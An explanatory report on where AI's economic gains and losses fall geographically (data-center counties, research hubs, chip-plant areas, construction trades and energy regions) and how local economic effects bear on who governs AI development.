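# The Geography of AI's Economic Winners and Losers, and Its Effect on AI Governance

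## How a national economic change reaches particular places

The economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) differ from place to place. Companies build data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, where they can find land and electricity. The work those models can do is mostly office work, and offices cluster in big cities. AI investment is therefore distributed quite differently from the jobs at risk. People in different places may also want different things from AI governance, meaning the rules and decisions, from local zoning to national law, that shape how companies build AI and how people use it.

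In spring 2026 a developer announced a data center project called Stratos in Box Elder County, a rural and heavily Republican part of northern Utah. The plan covered 40,000 acres and included a natural gas plant to supply 9 gigawatts, more than double what the whole state uses, according to New Lines Magazine's *The AI Boom Sparks a Rural Rebellion in Utah*. The Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* lists thousands of construction jobs, permanent careers and long-term public revenue as expected benefits. The county commission approved the project on May 4, after negotiating conditions such as a 55-decibel noise limit. Hundreds of Utah residents filled the county fairgrounds that day, many with yellow signs opposing the project, according to Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County approved the largest data center in the country* (2026). A month later the developer cut the plan in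 half. Water was the main complaint, and many locals paid a $15 fee to register an objection to moving a ranch's water to the site, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026).

More than a million people work in Manhattan's office towers each day, many of them in occupations that AI is already disrupting, according to the New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future*. The comptroller, Mark Levine, and a team of economists think AI is about as likely to help the city's economy as to hurt it. Levine also said that Wall Street has prospered partly by financing the AI boom, according to Route Fifty's *AI is a 'New York story'* (2026). So the city's economy depends partly on the success of a technology that could put many of its workers' jobs at risk.

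### Investment, prices and the demand for labor

AI reaches a place through investment, through prices and through employers' demand for the labor of the people there.

Investment is the most visible way a national economic change reaches particular places. It brings construction crews, equipment, tax payments and sometimes a power plant. Investment in data centers is moving toward rural areas. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) counted more than 3,000 operating U.S. data centers and more than 1,500 in development. As the accompanying chart shows, 67% of the planned data centers are rural, compared with 13% of those already operating.

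Price changes can affect people who live far from any data center. Electricity is the clearest case, because utilities in many states share one grid and one wholesale market. PJM, the largest American grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) explain in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report, that new demand can raise or lower household rates. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which lowers rates. Where generation is scarce, the same demand can raise the price for everyone. Effects on housing prices are more local. A growing employer raises both wages and housing costs in the area, which helps a homeowner who works there and hurts a renter who doesn't.

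Displacement is the loss of work that occurs when a machine or program takes over tasks people were paid to do. The same program can also raise the demand for labor by making workers more productive and so more worth hiring. AI exposure is the share of a job's or a place's work that AI can do or already does. It doesn't distinguish between these two effects, so high exposure can accompany job losses, job gains or neither.

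### Why the effects stay local

Economists trace these changes through local labor markets, areas where most people both live and work. American studies use either single counties or groups of counties called commuting zones. The choice matters because a job in one county may go to a commuter from a neighboring county.

Some local labor markets attract far more of an industry than others because of agglomeration, the productivity gain that firms and workers get from being near others in related work. *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019) attributes this gain mainly to the ease of finding specialized suppliers and employees in a large cluster, and to firms there picking up one another's ideas and staff. It cites Silicon Valley's survival despite high costs as evidence. Congestion works against agglomeration, because land and labor become more expensive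 and traffic gets worse as a place grows.

A local multiplier is the number of further local jobs that one new job creates. The new employer buys from local suppliers, and its workers spend their pay at local shops and clinics. Agglomeration may add to the total, while congestion reduces it as rising costs drive other employers away. Bartik and Sotherland count the original job in their figures, so their multiplier of 1.5 means half a further job. Excluding the original job, they find 0.3 to 0.8 further jobs in a local labor market. For a single county, they find between slightly below zero and 0.2, which suggests that much of the benefit goes to neighboring counties. Estimates for high-tech industries are higher, at about two further jobs for each new one, but they apply to places that already have a high-tech cluster, not to a ranching county with no software firms.

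The additional jobs also don't necessarily go to existing residents. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* estimates that each new job in a tradable industry, one that sells outside the city, creates about one service job. Workers from other regions took most of those service jobs, and the study found no significant gain for existing residents. This matters politically because existing residents are the people who attend zoning hearings.

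When local work disappears, the textbook answer is that people leave for places with more of it, and the damage spreads thinly over the whole country. The best recent test comes from the China shock, the rapid rise in Chinese imports that hit some American manufacturing areas hard. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, followed individual workers for two decades and found the reverse: manufacturing workers in the affected areas became less likely to leave than similar workers elsewhere. The authors offer several plausible explanations without choosing among them:

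- Moving costs money, and a household in trouble has less of it.
- Family ties and a sense of belonging hold people where they are.
- Income support goes further in a town where living costs have fallen.
- The places where a furniture worker's skills would be useful were often losing furniture jobs too.

Migration still shrank the workforce in these areas, because the number of people moving in fell by more than the number moving out. When job growth returned after about 2010, new workers, many of them young adults and immigrants, filled most of the jobs. A local economy can therefore recover even if the people who were originally harmed do not. It is uncertain whether office workers would stay put in the same way. The drop in departures came entirely from white men in manufacturing, and a Manhattan analyst with savings and a degree may find it easier to move. The last reason on the list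 could still apply, though, if AI reduces demand for analysts in every large city at once.

### Measuring exposure

To compare places, researchers combine two kinds of number: how exposed each occupation is, and how common that occupation is locally. For a county *c*, the exposure score is

E_c = Σ_o (s_co × e_o)

where s_co is occupation *o*'s share of the county's jobs, e_o is that occupation's exposure, and the sum runs over all occupations. Take an invented case with two kinds of work. Office jobs have an exposure of 0.5 and all other jobs 0.1. A county where 30% of jobs are office jobs scores 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.22. A county with 10% office jobs scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.14. Three times the office work yields a score only about half as high again, because every county has plenty of jobs that AI barely touches. Real scores bunch together in the same way.

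The results depend heavily on e_o, and researchers' estimates of it have changed. In the late 2010s, Brookings' *Countering the geographical impacts of automation* used consultants' forecasts in which low-wage work was the easiest to automate. It rated small manufacturing cities such as Kokomo, Indiana, as the most vulnerable places and San Jose, California, as one of the safest. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally 2026), also from Brookings, based e_o on records of how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and gave uses that automate a task twice the weight of uses that assist a person. It placed Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose, among the highly exposed. Both reports calculated local exposure in much the same way, and the mix of local jobs had hardly changed enough to explain the reversal. Muro and colleagues add that their scores do not imply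 that job losses are imminent.

### From a score to a cause

The same formula becomes a shift-share measure when e_o is replaced with a change that happened nationally. The measure combines local job shares with national shifts to estimate how hard a national or global change hits a place. If office employment falls by 10% across the country and all other employment grows by 1%, the county with 30% office jobs has a predicted change of 0.30 × (−10%) + 0.70 × 1% = −2.3%. For the county with 10% office jobs, the predicted change is −0.1%. Researchers can then test whether places with a worse predicted shock lost more jobs or voted differently afterwards.

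Comparing counties where employers adopted a lot of AI with counties where they adopted little can be badly misleading. Firms that are already shrinking may buy AI to cut costs, in which case the decline caused the adoption. Or fast-growing cities may adopt AI first, making it look like the source of jobs it did not create. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, an outside source of variation that changes how much of the cause a place receives and affects the outcome in no other way. Shift-share measures make up about an eighth of all instruments in the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American outlet for new economics research, according to *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024). The best-known one replaces American imports from China with those of eight other rich countries, so that a purely American slump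 or boom cannot distort the measure.

Such an instrument can fail if the industries with the worst national shifts happen to cluster in places with unrelated troubles. It can also fail if there are too few shifts, because with only two or three, a coincidence can look like an effect, however many counties are in the data. The shares may also be too generic, as Borusyak and colleagues put it, because a county's mix of industries determines its exposure to nearly every economic event, not just the one under study.

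A subtler mistake is to include a city's own growth in the national figure used to explain that growth. *Local Multipliers In United States Cities* (van Dijk, 2015) found this mistake in the economist Enrico Moretti's widely cited multiplier of 1.59 additional service jobs for each new tradable job. Excluding each city from its own national figure lowered the estimate to 1.38, and adding other corrections lowered it to 0.84. However, the journal version, *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017), arrived at 1.6 to 1.7. Because the estimates vary this much, anyone quoting a single multiplier for a proposed project should probably say which estimate it is.

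In studies of AI, the shortage of independent shifts looks like the hardest of these problems. If new models affect programmers, analysts and marketers at about the same time, hundreds of occupation codes provide only a handful of independent shifts. A county's share of office jobs is also far from specific to AI, since it also predicts how the county will respond to remote work and to a fall in the stock market.

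### Who decides

The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) states that "no single agency approves a data center," which is also true well beyond Utah. Cities and counties usually review a project first, through zoning. In Utah, a project that fits the existing rules generally gets an administrative review without a hearing, while one that needs a rezoning requires a public hearing and a decision by the local government. The same project can therefore get little public attention in one county and meet strong opposition in the next, depending on what the code already allows. Box Elder County adopted a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, five weeks after approving Stratos, and The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported at the time that the county's code had no standards for data centers.

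States hold more power than the hearings suggest. Stratos came through a state body, the Military Installation Development Authority, which has its own land-use powers inside its project areas. State law still required the county's consent, but KUER's *Box Elder's commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026) reports that the commissioners felt they had little choice, and one said they were the last to know. State legislatures write tax breaks and can override local rules, which is called preemption. A West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit data centers "in any way," according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. State utility commissions approve most retail electricity rates, so they decide how much of a new power line's cost households pay. Governors can also act. In the summer of 2026, New York's governor paused state environmental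 permits for new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies run for themselves, and the governor of Texas ordered a pause pending an audit.

The federal government regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, but federal law leaves most decisions about where to build power plants to the states. Congress could take more control by regulating data centers directly, attaching conditions to federal money or overriding state limits, although it cannot order state officials to carry out its policies, according to Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service analysis. In 2025, the House passed a broader bill that would have preempted state and local AI laws for a decade, but the provision did not become law. The Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group,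 points out that the provision would have covered data centers too. Presidents can direct federal agencies and apply pressure. President Trump ordered faster federal permitting in July 2025, and in March 2026 he announced a pledge under which AI companies would pay the full cost of their power. Lawson and colleagues note that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

Most of these powers apply to buildings and power lines. A county can refuse to rezone a field, but zoning boards have no control over whether a Manhattan bank uses software to draft its reports. Levine has responded to the risk by asking the city for larger budget reserves. Office workers who fear for their jobs mostly have to wait for a state legislature, Congress or an election, whereas residents can object to a data center at the next local meeting.

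A place's economic gains or losses from AI may not predict whether its residents want development to speed up or slow down. Many people in Box Elder heard the promises of jobs and revenue and still opposed the project. In Manhattan, where losses might be expected to build support for slowing AI, some of the largest employers make money from the boom. For local interests to shape AI policy, residents have to notice a gain or loss, connect it with AI, and find an official with the power to act on it.

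## The places that gain from AI investment

An AI company's spending becomes income in several kinds of place. Salaries go to researchers, who mostly live in a few expensive cities. Spending on computing passes down a longer chain. Cloud companies buy chips, contractors hire electricians to wire data centers, power plants burn gas, and mines sell copper for cables and transformers. Some of these payments last a few months and others decades. In most places, a large part of the money soon goes to suppliers and shareholders elsewhere.

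### Research hubs

The San Francisco Bay Area had 13% of the country's AI-related job postings, according to Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). Thirty metro areas had two-thirds of them, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*. The newest figures, from the real estate company CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), are for workers instead of postings. In June 2026 the Bay Area had nearly 99,000 AI workers and the New York area nearly 68,000. Together with Seattle and Washington, D.C., they had 37% of American AI jobs. These numbers imply that the Bay Area had about 15% of the country's AI workers. That share can't be compared directly with its 13% of postings, so it doesn't show that AI work became more concentrated after 2025.

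Other cities may wait a long time for their share. Brookings cites the economist Aakash Kalyani and colleagues, who estimate that a new technology can take around 50 years to spread fully, and that the places where it starts keep the highest-skill jobs for decades. But *Local Heterogeneity in Artificial Intelligence Jobs over Time and Space* (Andreadis, Kalotychou and colleagues, 2025) reports rapid growth in AI job postings in unexpected places such as Maries County, Missouri. In a county that small, though, a handful of openings could produce a high growth rate.

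In the Bay Area, AI investment goes mainly to engineers and landlords. The average tech wage there is about $195,000, and AI companies have accounted for 30% of San Francisco's office leasing since 2019. The region has gained much less overall than it has in AI jobs. It added more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year, but its total tech workforce has shrunk by 6% since 2022, according to CBRE. Some of the new AI workers are probably existing programmers who learned new skills.

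### Share gains and state taxes

Tech companies often pay employees partly in shares, so a rise in share prices increases their income and their taxes. California's income tax relies heavily on such pay and on investment gains. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, has risen by more than 150% since late 2022. The state's income tax collections grew at double their historical rate over the last three fiscal years, according to *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature. The office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) put income tax revenue at $131.3 billion for 2024–25 and $152.4 billion for 2025–26.

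AI accounts for only part of this. In late 2025 the office estimated that rising AI shares had added about $11 billion to tax collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025). It also estimated that stock pay at some of the largest tech companies made up about 10% of all income tax withholding in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom*. AI can explain only some of that 10%, because those companies paid people in shares long before the AI boom.

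Nearly all of the $11 billion went to public schools and reserves, because the state constitution requires the state to put more money into both when revenue rises. A school district in the Central Valley can therefore gain when Bay Area share prices rise. Texas has no income tax, so its government gets no such windfall when its residents' shares go up.

The windfall also gives the state government a stake in the boom. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that California's last budget relied on AI revenue to delay major healthcare cuts. The Legislative Analyst's Office now thinks the boom looks like a speculative bubble. Its main forecast already allows for a weaker market and still has the annual deficit reaching $15 billion by 2028–29. If the market crashed in 2027, the deficit would be about $35 billion, more than the state's reserves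 could cover.

### Chip plants in Arizona

Intel and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, have committed to invest about $300 billion in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper by Wu and Liu, estimates how many local jobs this investment had created.

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the plants with growth that Phoenix would have had anyway. Wu and Liu used synthetic difference-in-differences, a method that builds an artificial comparison county out of real ones. For each of 11 industries, they chose the 40 counties closest to Maricopa in the number of people working in that industry. They left out neighboring counties, where the plants might also have created jobs, and counties with large chip projects of their own. The method then weights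 the 40 counties so that their combined employment follows Maricopa's path before TSMC began building in April 2021. The estimated effect is

τ = (M_after − M_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where M is the logarithm of Maricopa's employment and C is the same for the weighted comparison counties. The "after" figures average the 19 quarters from the start of construction to the end of 2025. The "before" figures give the most weight to the earlier quarters that best predict the later ones. For companies that construct nonresidential buildings, τ was 0.283. Since e^0.283 is about 1.33, employment was 33% higher than the comparison predicts.

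The investment added an average of about 16,800 jobs over the period. By 2025 the figure was 26,500, or about 1.5% of the county's earlier employment. Construction accounted for 14,900 of those jobs and supply-chain industries for the other 11,600. Over the full period, more than 80% of the supply-chain jobs were in wholesale trade and technical services. The chip industry had no measurable net gain in jobs.

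Chip plants need a lot of machinery and few people. The industry invests about $100,000 a year per employee, compared with $16,000 across all manufacturing. TSMC hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel was cutting jobs in the same county, and the estimate subtracts those cuts. Specialized suppliers also tend to stay where they are until a new location is large enough to justify the cost of moving. Until then, Arizona imports many of the parts from Taiwan, and the local jobs are in selling, installing and maintaining them.

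The construction result is the strongest. The supply-chain estimates are less certain because a test comparing Maricopa with counties that had no such investment could rule out chance in only four of the eight industries. The method also assumes that, from 2021 onward, nothing else set Maricopa apart. The pandemic recovery is the most obvious thing that could violate this assumption, but Wu and Liu found that neither remote work nor population growth explained the main results.

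Construction workers benefited first, and building will continue for years because the companies have made less than a quarter of their planned investment. Employment in shops, restaurants and other local services was 3% to 8% higher than in the comparison counties. Consumer prices also rose about 5 percentage points more than in those counties, and house prices about 4 points more, so some residents may have faced higher prices without gaining from the boom. Wu and Liu consider the evidence for these wider effects only suggestive.

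Federal taxpayers paid about $550,000 in grants per job, or close to $1 million with tax credits. Earlier stimulus programs cost $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The cost per job should fall as more plants open, and Congress passed the subsidies mostly for national security rather than to create jobs. That purpose and the 2021 start date, which came before the current boom, both limit how much of Maricopa's gain can be attributed to AI.

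Maricopa's gains are also unusually large. Wu and Liu cite a study that found that, across all the counties the subsidies potentially affected, the average gain was only 110 to 180 chip jobs and 140 to 200 construction jobs.

### Data-center sites

Northern and coastal cities have many of the existing data centers, but the South and Midwest will get three-quarters of the planned ones. The table gives Pew Research Center's counts for selected states in February 2026.

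| State | Operating | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | 398 | 287 |
| Texas | 296 | 170 |
| Georgia | 94 | 141 |
| Illinois | 139 | 123 |
| Arizona | 98 | 86 |
| Ohio | 166 | 57 |
| California | 277 | 54 |
| Indiana | 38 | 54 |
| New York | 148 | 6 |

Virginia, Texas and Georgia together have 38% of the planned data center sites. California and New York, which have the two largest groups of AI workers, have about 4%. The planned sites are mostly rural, and 39% are in counties that don't yet have a data center. These percentages are based on the number of sites rather than the money invested, so a small building in a city counts as much as a giant rural campus. The planned sites also include land where construction hasn't started.

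The landowner gets a single large payment. Construction crews work on each building for a year or more, and then a much smaller staff runs it. Local government collects property tax for as long as the building operates, unless it has granted an exemption. Much of a data center's cost goes to chips and other equipment made elsewhere, so that money doesn't reach local workers. The net effect on jobs in the host county is still uncertain, and Brookings has already revised its first estimates.

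### Construction workers

Spending on data-center construction rose 8.6% in September 2026 alone, according to *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (Obando, 2026). The same article gives an annualized growth rate of 217% since May, which works out to about 47% over four months. Data-center spending jumped again in October while factory construction spending fell, according to *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026).

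Construction employment has grown far more slowly than spending on data centers. The United States had 124,000 more construction jobs in October 2026 than a year earlier, a rise of 1.5% (Contractor, *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October*, 2026). Electricians should be among the biggest winners, since their union says electrical work accounts for 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center (Fortune, 2026). But electrical contractors employed only 1.4% more people in December 2025 than a year before (YCharts, *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees*, 2026), while spending on new data centers grew by 32% over the first ten months of 2025.

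Data centers seem to be taking many of their workers from other projects. Data center work is often more profitable for contractors, which worsens labor shortages for apartments, factories and healthcare buildings, according to Fortune (2026). Electricians gain from this competition, but a town that needs a clinic may have to wait longer for it.

Construction job growth only loosely matches the locations of planned data centers. Between July 2025 and July 2026, 173 of 360 metro areas gained construction jobs, according to the Associated General Contractors' *Fewer Than Half Of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs* (2026). Construction employment grew by 27% in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and by 14% in Columbus, Ohio. Atlanta lost 3,700 construction jobs, even though Georgia has the third-highest number of planned data centers. The group's later release, *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction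 Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026), shows Atlanta with the largest loss in the country.

The association, which represents construction companies, attributes most of the industry's momentum to data centers and a few other kinds of project. These figures can't confirm that, because they don't count workers on data-center sites separately. For most metro areas, the government even publishes construction, mining and logging as a single total, according to Construction Citizen (2026).

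The evidence on pay is better, although it comes mostly from companies that sell payroll and hiring services. Workers in the relevant trades earn about 7% more in counties with heavy data-center construction than similar workers elsewhere, according to Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots*. The premium for plumbers and pipefitters is 20%. Gusto adjusted for living costs, occupation and company size, but some of these counties may have paid more before the data centers arrived.

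There is little sign that AI data centers have raised construction wages nationally. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* finds no dramatic increase in overall construction wages. The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, only 1.3% more than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures quoted by the recruitment company Classet.

Much higher figures usually include overtime and travel payments. Classet describes electricians in Plano, Texas, who make $280,000 a year. They would make $130,000 to $150,000 without the seventh working day, the double-time pay and the daily allowance for living away from home. The allowance goes to people who came for the job and probably send much of their pay home, which would limit the gain to the local economy. Motels and restaurants near the site get some of the money until the crew leaves.

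Construction booms also raise costs. Building costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas rose by more than 7% in a year, compared with 3.9% nationally, according to Oxford Economics, which links the increases to data centers. In Pittsburgh, however, construction employment fell by 6% over roughly the same period, so competition for local workers is unlikely to fully explain the increase there.

### Gas, power equipment and copper

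Energy and mining regions can gain from AI without hosting a data center, but it is harder to tell how much of their income comes from AI.

A gas-fired power plant may buy fuel for decades. The money goes to gas producers and their workers, to mineral owners through royalties, and to states that tax production. Some of it leaves the region because shareholders and mineral owners live elsewhere. A shale well produces much of its gas in its first few years, so local income depends on continued drilling. Gas exports and ordinary electricity demand also support drilling in West Texas and Appalachia, so a rise in gas income there does not by itself show that AI is the cause.

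AI investment can even make it harder for the gas industry to keep skilled workers. In July 2026, oilfield service companies in the Dallas Federal Reserve district were losing them to power and AI projects, according to the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular collection of accounts from local businesses (Axios, 2026). Workers who can move between the two industries gain from that competition, whichever one they choose.

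Businesses in the same edition reported that AI construction was increasing demand for steel, transformers and electrical components. In June, manufacturing had the strongest hiring of any sector in several Federal Reserve districts, partly because of data centers and partly because of defense work, according to the Associated General Contractors' summary of the previous edition. The towns that make this equipment are often far from the data centers that use it. Their factory workers benefit as long as the orders last, while the profits go to owners elsewhere. These accounts are useful early signs, but they don't measure how many factory jobs depend on AI.

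The link to mining is even less direct. Arizona produces most of the copper mined in the United States, and data centers need copper for wiring and cooling. But copper sells at a world price, so an Arizona mine gains from AI demand even if none of its copper goes into a data center. It also gains from other demand, such as for electric cars and power lines, so AI's contribution is hard to separate. New mines take many years to open, so for now any gain goes mainly to the owners of existing mines, and to their workers if higher prices lead to more hiring or better pay.

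### How long each gain lasts

| Type of place | Source of gain | Main recipients | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research hubs | Salaries, stock pay, office leases | Engineers, landlords, local services | As long as the cluster lasts |
| States that tax share income | Taxes on stock pay and investment gains | Schools, state services | Until share prices fall |
| Chip-plant areas | Construction, then production | Builders, wholesalers, technicians | Years of building, then decades with fewer jobs |
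| Data-center sites | Land sales, construction, property tax | Landowners, building crews, local government | One payment for land; a year or more of building; tax for the building's life |
| Construction labor markets | Higher pay and overtime | Electricians, plumbers, contractors | Length of each project |
| Gas regions | Fuel sales | Producers, mineral owners, state governments | A few years per well, longer with new drilling |
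| Power-equipment towns | Orders for transformers and other equipment | Factory owners and workers | As long as orders last |
| Copper-mining areas | Higher world prices | Mine owners, some workers | Decades, but rising and falling with the price |

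## What a data center does to the county that hosts it

Data center operators want large, flat sites near high-voltage power lines and long-distance fiber cables. They tend to hide their identities while they negotiate, so residents often learn about a project late. Amazon works through a company called Vadata, and Google through subsidiaries such as Design LLC (Bahar and Wright, 2026, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*). Some Virginia localities have signed agreements to keep the plans confidential. Most of the jobs come during construction, while much of the tax revenue comes later, from the computers inside the building.

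### From construction to replacement servers

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which audits state programs for Virginia's legislature, gives the most detailed account of a project's life. It reports that about 1,500 people work on a site at the height of construction. One building takes 12 to 18 months, and a campus of several buildings can take five years or more. Construction accounts for about 20% of the investment, most of which probably stays in the state, though not necessarily in the county. Computers and mechanical equipment account for 68%, most of which leaves Virginia.

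Once open, a typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. Average pay is about $100,000 a year. Some distribution centers employ nearly eight times as many people for the same floor space. Hyperscale campuses typically have 50 to 200 operations staff, according to Bahar and Wright, and the largest have more. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 construction workers at its peak and now has more than 300 permanent jobs. At a colocation center, where the owner rents space to other companies for their computers, the tenants usually keep their technical staff at their own headquarters.

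Owners replace the computers about every five years. This creates little local work but matters a great deal to the county's budget, because Virginia's local governments tax business equipment on its current value. Suppose a county values servers at 50% of their purchase price in the first year, then at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and charges $4.15 per $100 of value. Servers that cost $150 million would bring in $3.1 million in the first year and $0.6 million in the fifth, or $9.3 million over the five years. Replacing them at the same price in the sixth year would bring the annual payment back to $3.1 million. If the owner kept the old ones, the county would get at most a fifth of that.

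The tax revenue a county gets from a data center depends heavily on local rules. JLARC calculated that $150 million of equipment would yield $10.8 million over five years in the Virginia locality that collects the most and $0.4 million in the one that collects the least.

### How many of the jobs are new

JLARC's consultants estimated that data centers support 74,000 jobs in Virginia, 59,000 of them through construction. They used an input-output model, which estimates jobs from the industry's spending, including jobs at its suppliers and at the businesses where workers spend their pay. This kind of model counts an electrician's job on a data-center site as new even if the electrician left a hospital project to take it.

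In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, calls these gross jobs and tries to measure net jobs, the change in a county's employment after counting any losses elsewhere in the county. He studied Texas because the state publishes the dates and locations of data centers that receive its tax breaks. He used difference-in-differences, as Wu and Liu did for Arizona's chip plants, but without the weighted comparison counties. The method is reliable only if counties with and without new data centers would otherwise have grown at the same rate, so Hicks checked whether their growth rates matched before the openings.

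Each opening added about 195 jobs at companies that construct nonresidential buildings. Hicks found no significant gain in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Construction employment as a whole was already growing differently in the two groups of counties, and a separate quarter-by-quarter analysis found no significant gain there either. Workers may have moved from building houses to building data centers. Hicks concludes that the net effect on employment is zero, which goes somewhat further than the evidence, because fifty new jobs would be hard to detect in a large county.

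Yue and Zeng (2026) found larger gains in a nationwide study, *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel*. They compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% and wages by 1.1% in the first three years. Over the longer term, employment rose by about 3.5%, wages by about 5%, and building permits by 16%.

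Metropolitan counties gained the most, with 4.1% more employment and 5.5% higher wages. Less populous counties had negligible gains in both, although Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* mentions a small drop in unemployment there. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to agglomeration. A city already has the contractors, equipment suppliers and professional firms that a data center needs, while a rural county has to bring many of them in.

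Another possible explanation is that operators chose metropolitan counties that were about to grow anyway. Bahar and Wright found that between 2003 and 2007, private employment grew by 13.6% in counties that later got a large data center, compared with 7.8% in other counties. Yue and Zeng reduce this problem by choosing similar counties, but a gain that builds slowly could also appear if the host counties were already growing faster.

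### Why Bahar and Wright revised their estimate

In a May 2026 draft, Bahar and Wright tried to remove the effect of earlier growth from their study of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. Much as Wu and Liu did, they compared each county with a synthetic control, a mix of counties without a large data center, weighted to match its earlier growth. Six years after the data center opened, private employment was 4% to 5% higher than in the synthetic control, a difference of about 4,400 jobs in the median county. Wages were about 3% higher, and house prices showed no clear change.

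That is a lot of jobs for buildings with so few workers, and the draft's own results give reason to doubt that data centers created them. The gain in total employment was about as large in counties with one data center as in counties with four or more. If data centers caused the growth, counties with more of them should probably have had a larger gain.

Bahar and Wright also tried an instrument based on high-voltage substations, which attract data centers. It also predicted growth in finance and manufacturing, industries on which data centers have no plausible effect. Substations evidently go with general economic growth, so they did not treat this test as proof of causation. In an excerpt adapted for a trade magazine, they called the 22% gain in information jobs their least settled finding.

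In August, Brookings published revised results from Bahar and Wright, who had expanded their data to about 1,500 facilities. They now compared places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced and then canceled one of 52 projects. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, which comes to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2% to 5%.

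Part of the drop from 4,400 jobs arises because the May figure covers all private employment, while the August percentages cover only the two industries closest to data centers. The nearest equivalent in the May draft is the information sector, where the median county gained about 500 jobs. By that comparison, the estimate fell by more than half, and the wage gain disappeared. If data centers were creating thousands of jobs in shops and building firms, wages would probably have risen at least a little.

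The new total is also close to the number of people a hyperscale campus employs directly. *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, a May note by Bahar and Wright (2026), had already attributed the growth in data-processing jobs to the operators' own staff. That leaves little room for a local multiplier. Wright told Straight Arrow (*What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*) that a new data center looks from space like a bright dot that doesn't spread, whereas a large factory lights up the community around it over time.

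Counties where a data center was canceled are a better comparison than ordinary counties, because a developer thought each site good enough to announce. But the reason for the cancellation can bias the comparison. If the utility couldn't supply enough power, the county may also have had trouble attracting other employers, which would make data centers look better than they are. If residents of a prosperous, growing county blocked the project, the comparison would make data centers look worse than they are. With only 52 canceled projects, a few unusual counties could also change the result. The August estimate still seems more credible than the May one, because it deals more directly with how companies choose sites.

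### Hyperscale and colocation

The type of data center also affects who gains. In the May draft, information jobs rose by 43% in counties with only hyperscale centers and did not rise in counties with only colocation centers. The 43% increase amounts to only about 290 jobs, because the hyperscale counties had few information jobs to begin with. The difference between the two types remained when Bahar and Wright compared counties of similar size. In the August results, data-processing jobs grew around both types, but telecommunications jobs grew only around hyperscale centers, which need high-capacity fiber connections and staff to manage their networks.

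Hyperscale centers usually go to smaller counties than colocation centers do. The median hyperscale county had 36,000 private-sector jobs before its first large data center, compared with 366,000 for the median colocation county. Yue and Zeng found that rural counties gain little, but in Bahar and Wright's May draft, smaller counties had the larger percentage gain in employment, 5.6% compared with 3.3%. Bahar and Wright called a county rural if it was in the smaller half of their sample, so some of these counties may belong to metropolitan areas. The two results may therefore be compatible, but neither is good evidence that a remote county should expect a large increase in jobs.

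### Fiber cables and college graduates

Instead of looking for similar counties, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used a shift-share instrument based on old features of a county that attract data centers. Their May version used the county's distance from the nearest junction in the long-distance fiber network and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They multiplied each by the growth of data-center revenue abroad:

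Z_c = S_c × G

where S_c is county *c*'s exposure and G is the foreign growth. For fiber, G is growth in China. For the college share, it is growth in the rest of the world outside the United States and China. They used the two values of Z to predict each county's growth in data-center revenue from 1995 to 2020, and then estimated how other outcomes changed with the predicted revenue.

A roughly 2.7-fold increase in revenue (one unit on a natural-log scale) led to an estimated 3.9% more employment. The house price index rose by about 18 percentage points more over the 25 years. Total wages rose by 5.9%, but the number of tax returns also rose, so wages per return hardly changed. This suggests that total wages grew more because the county gained workers than because existing workers earned more.

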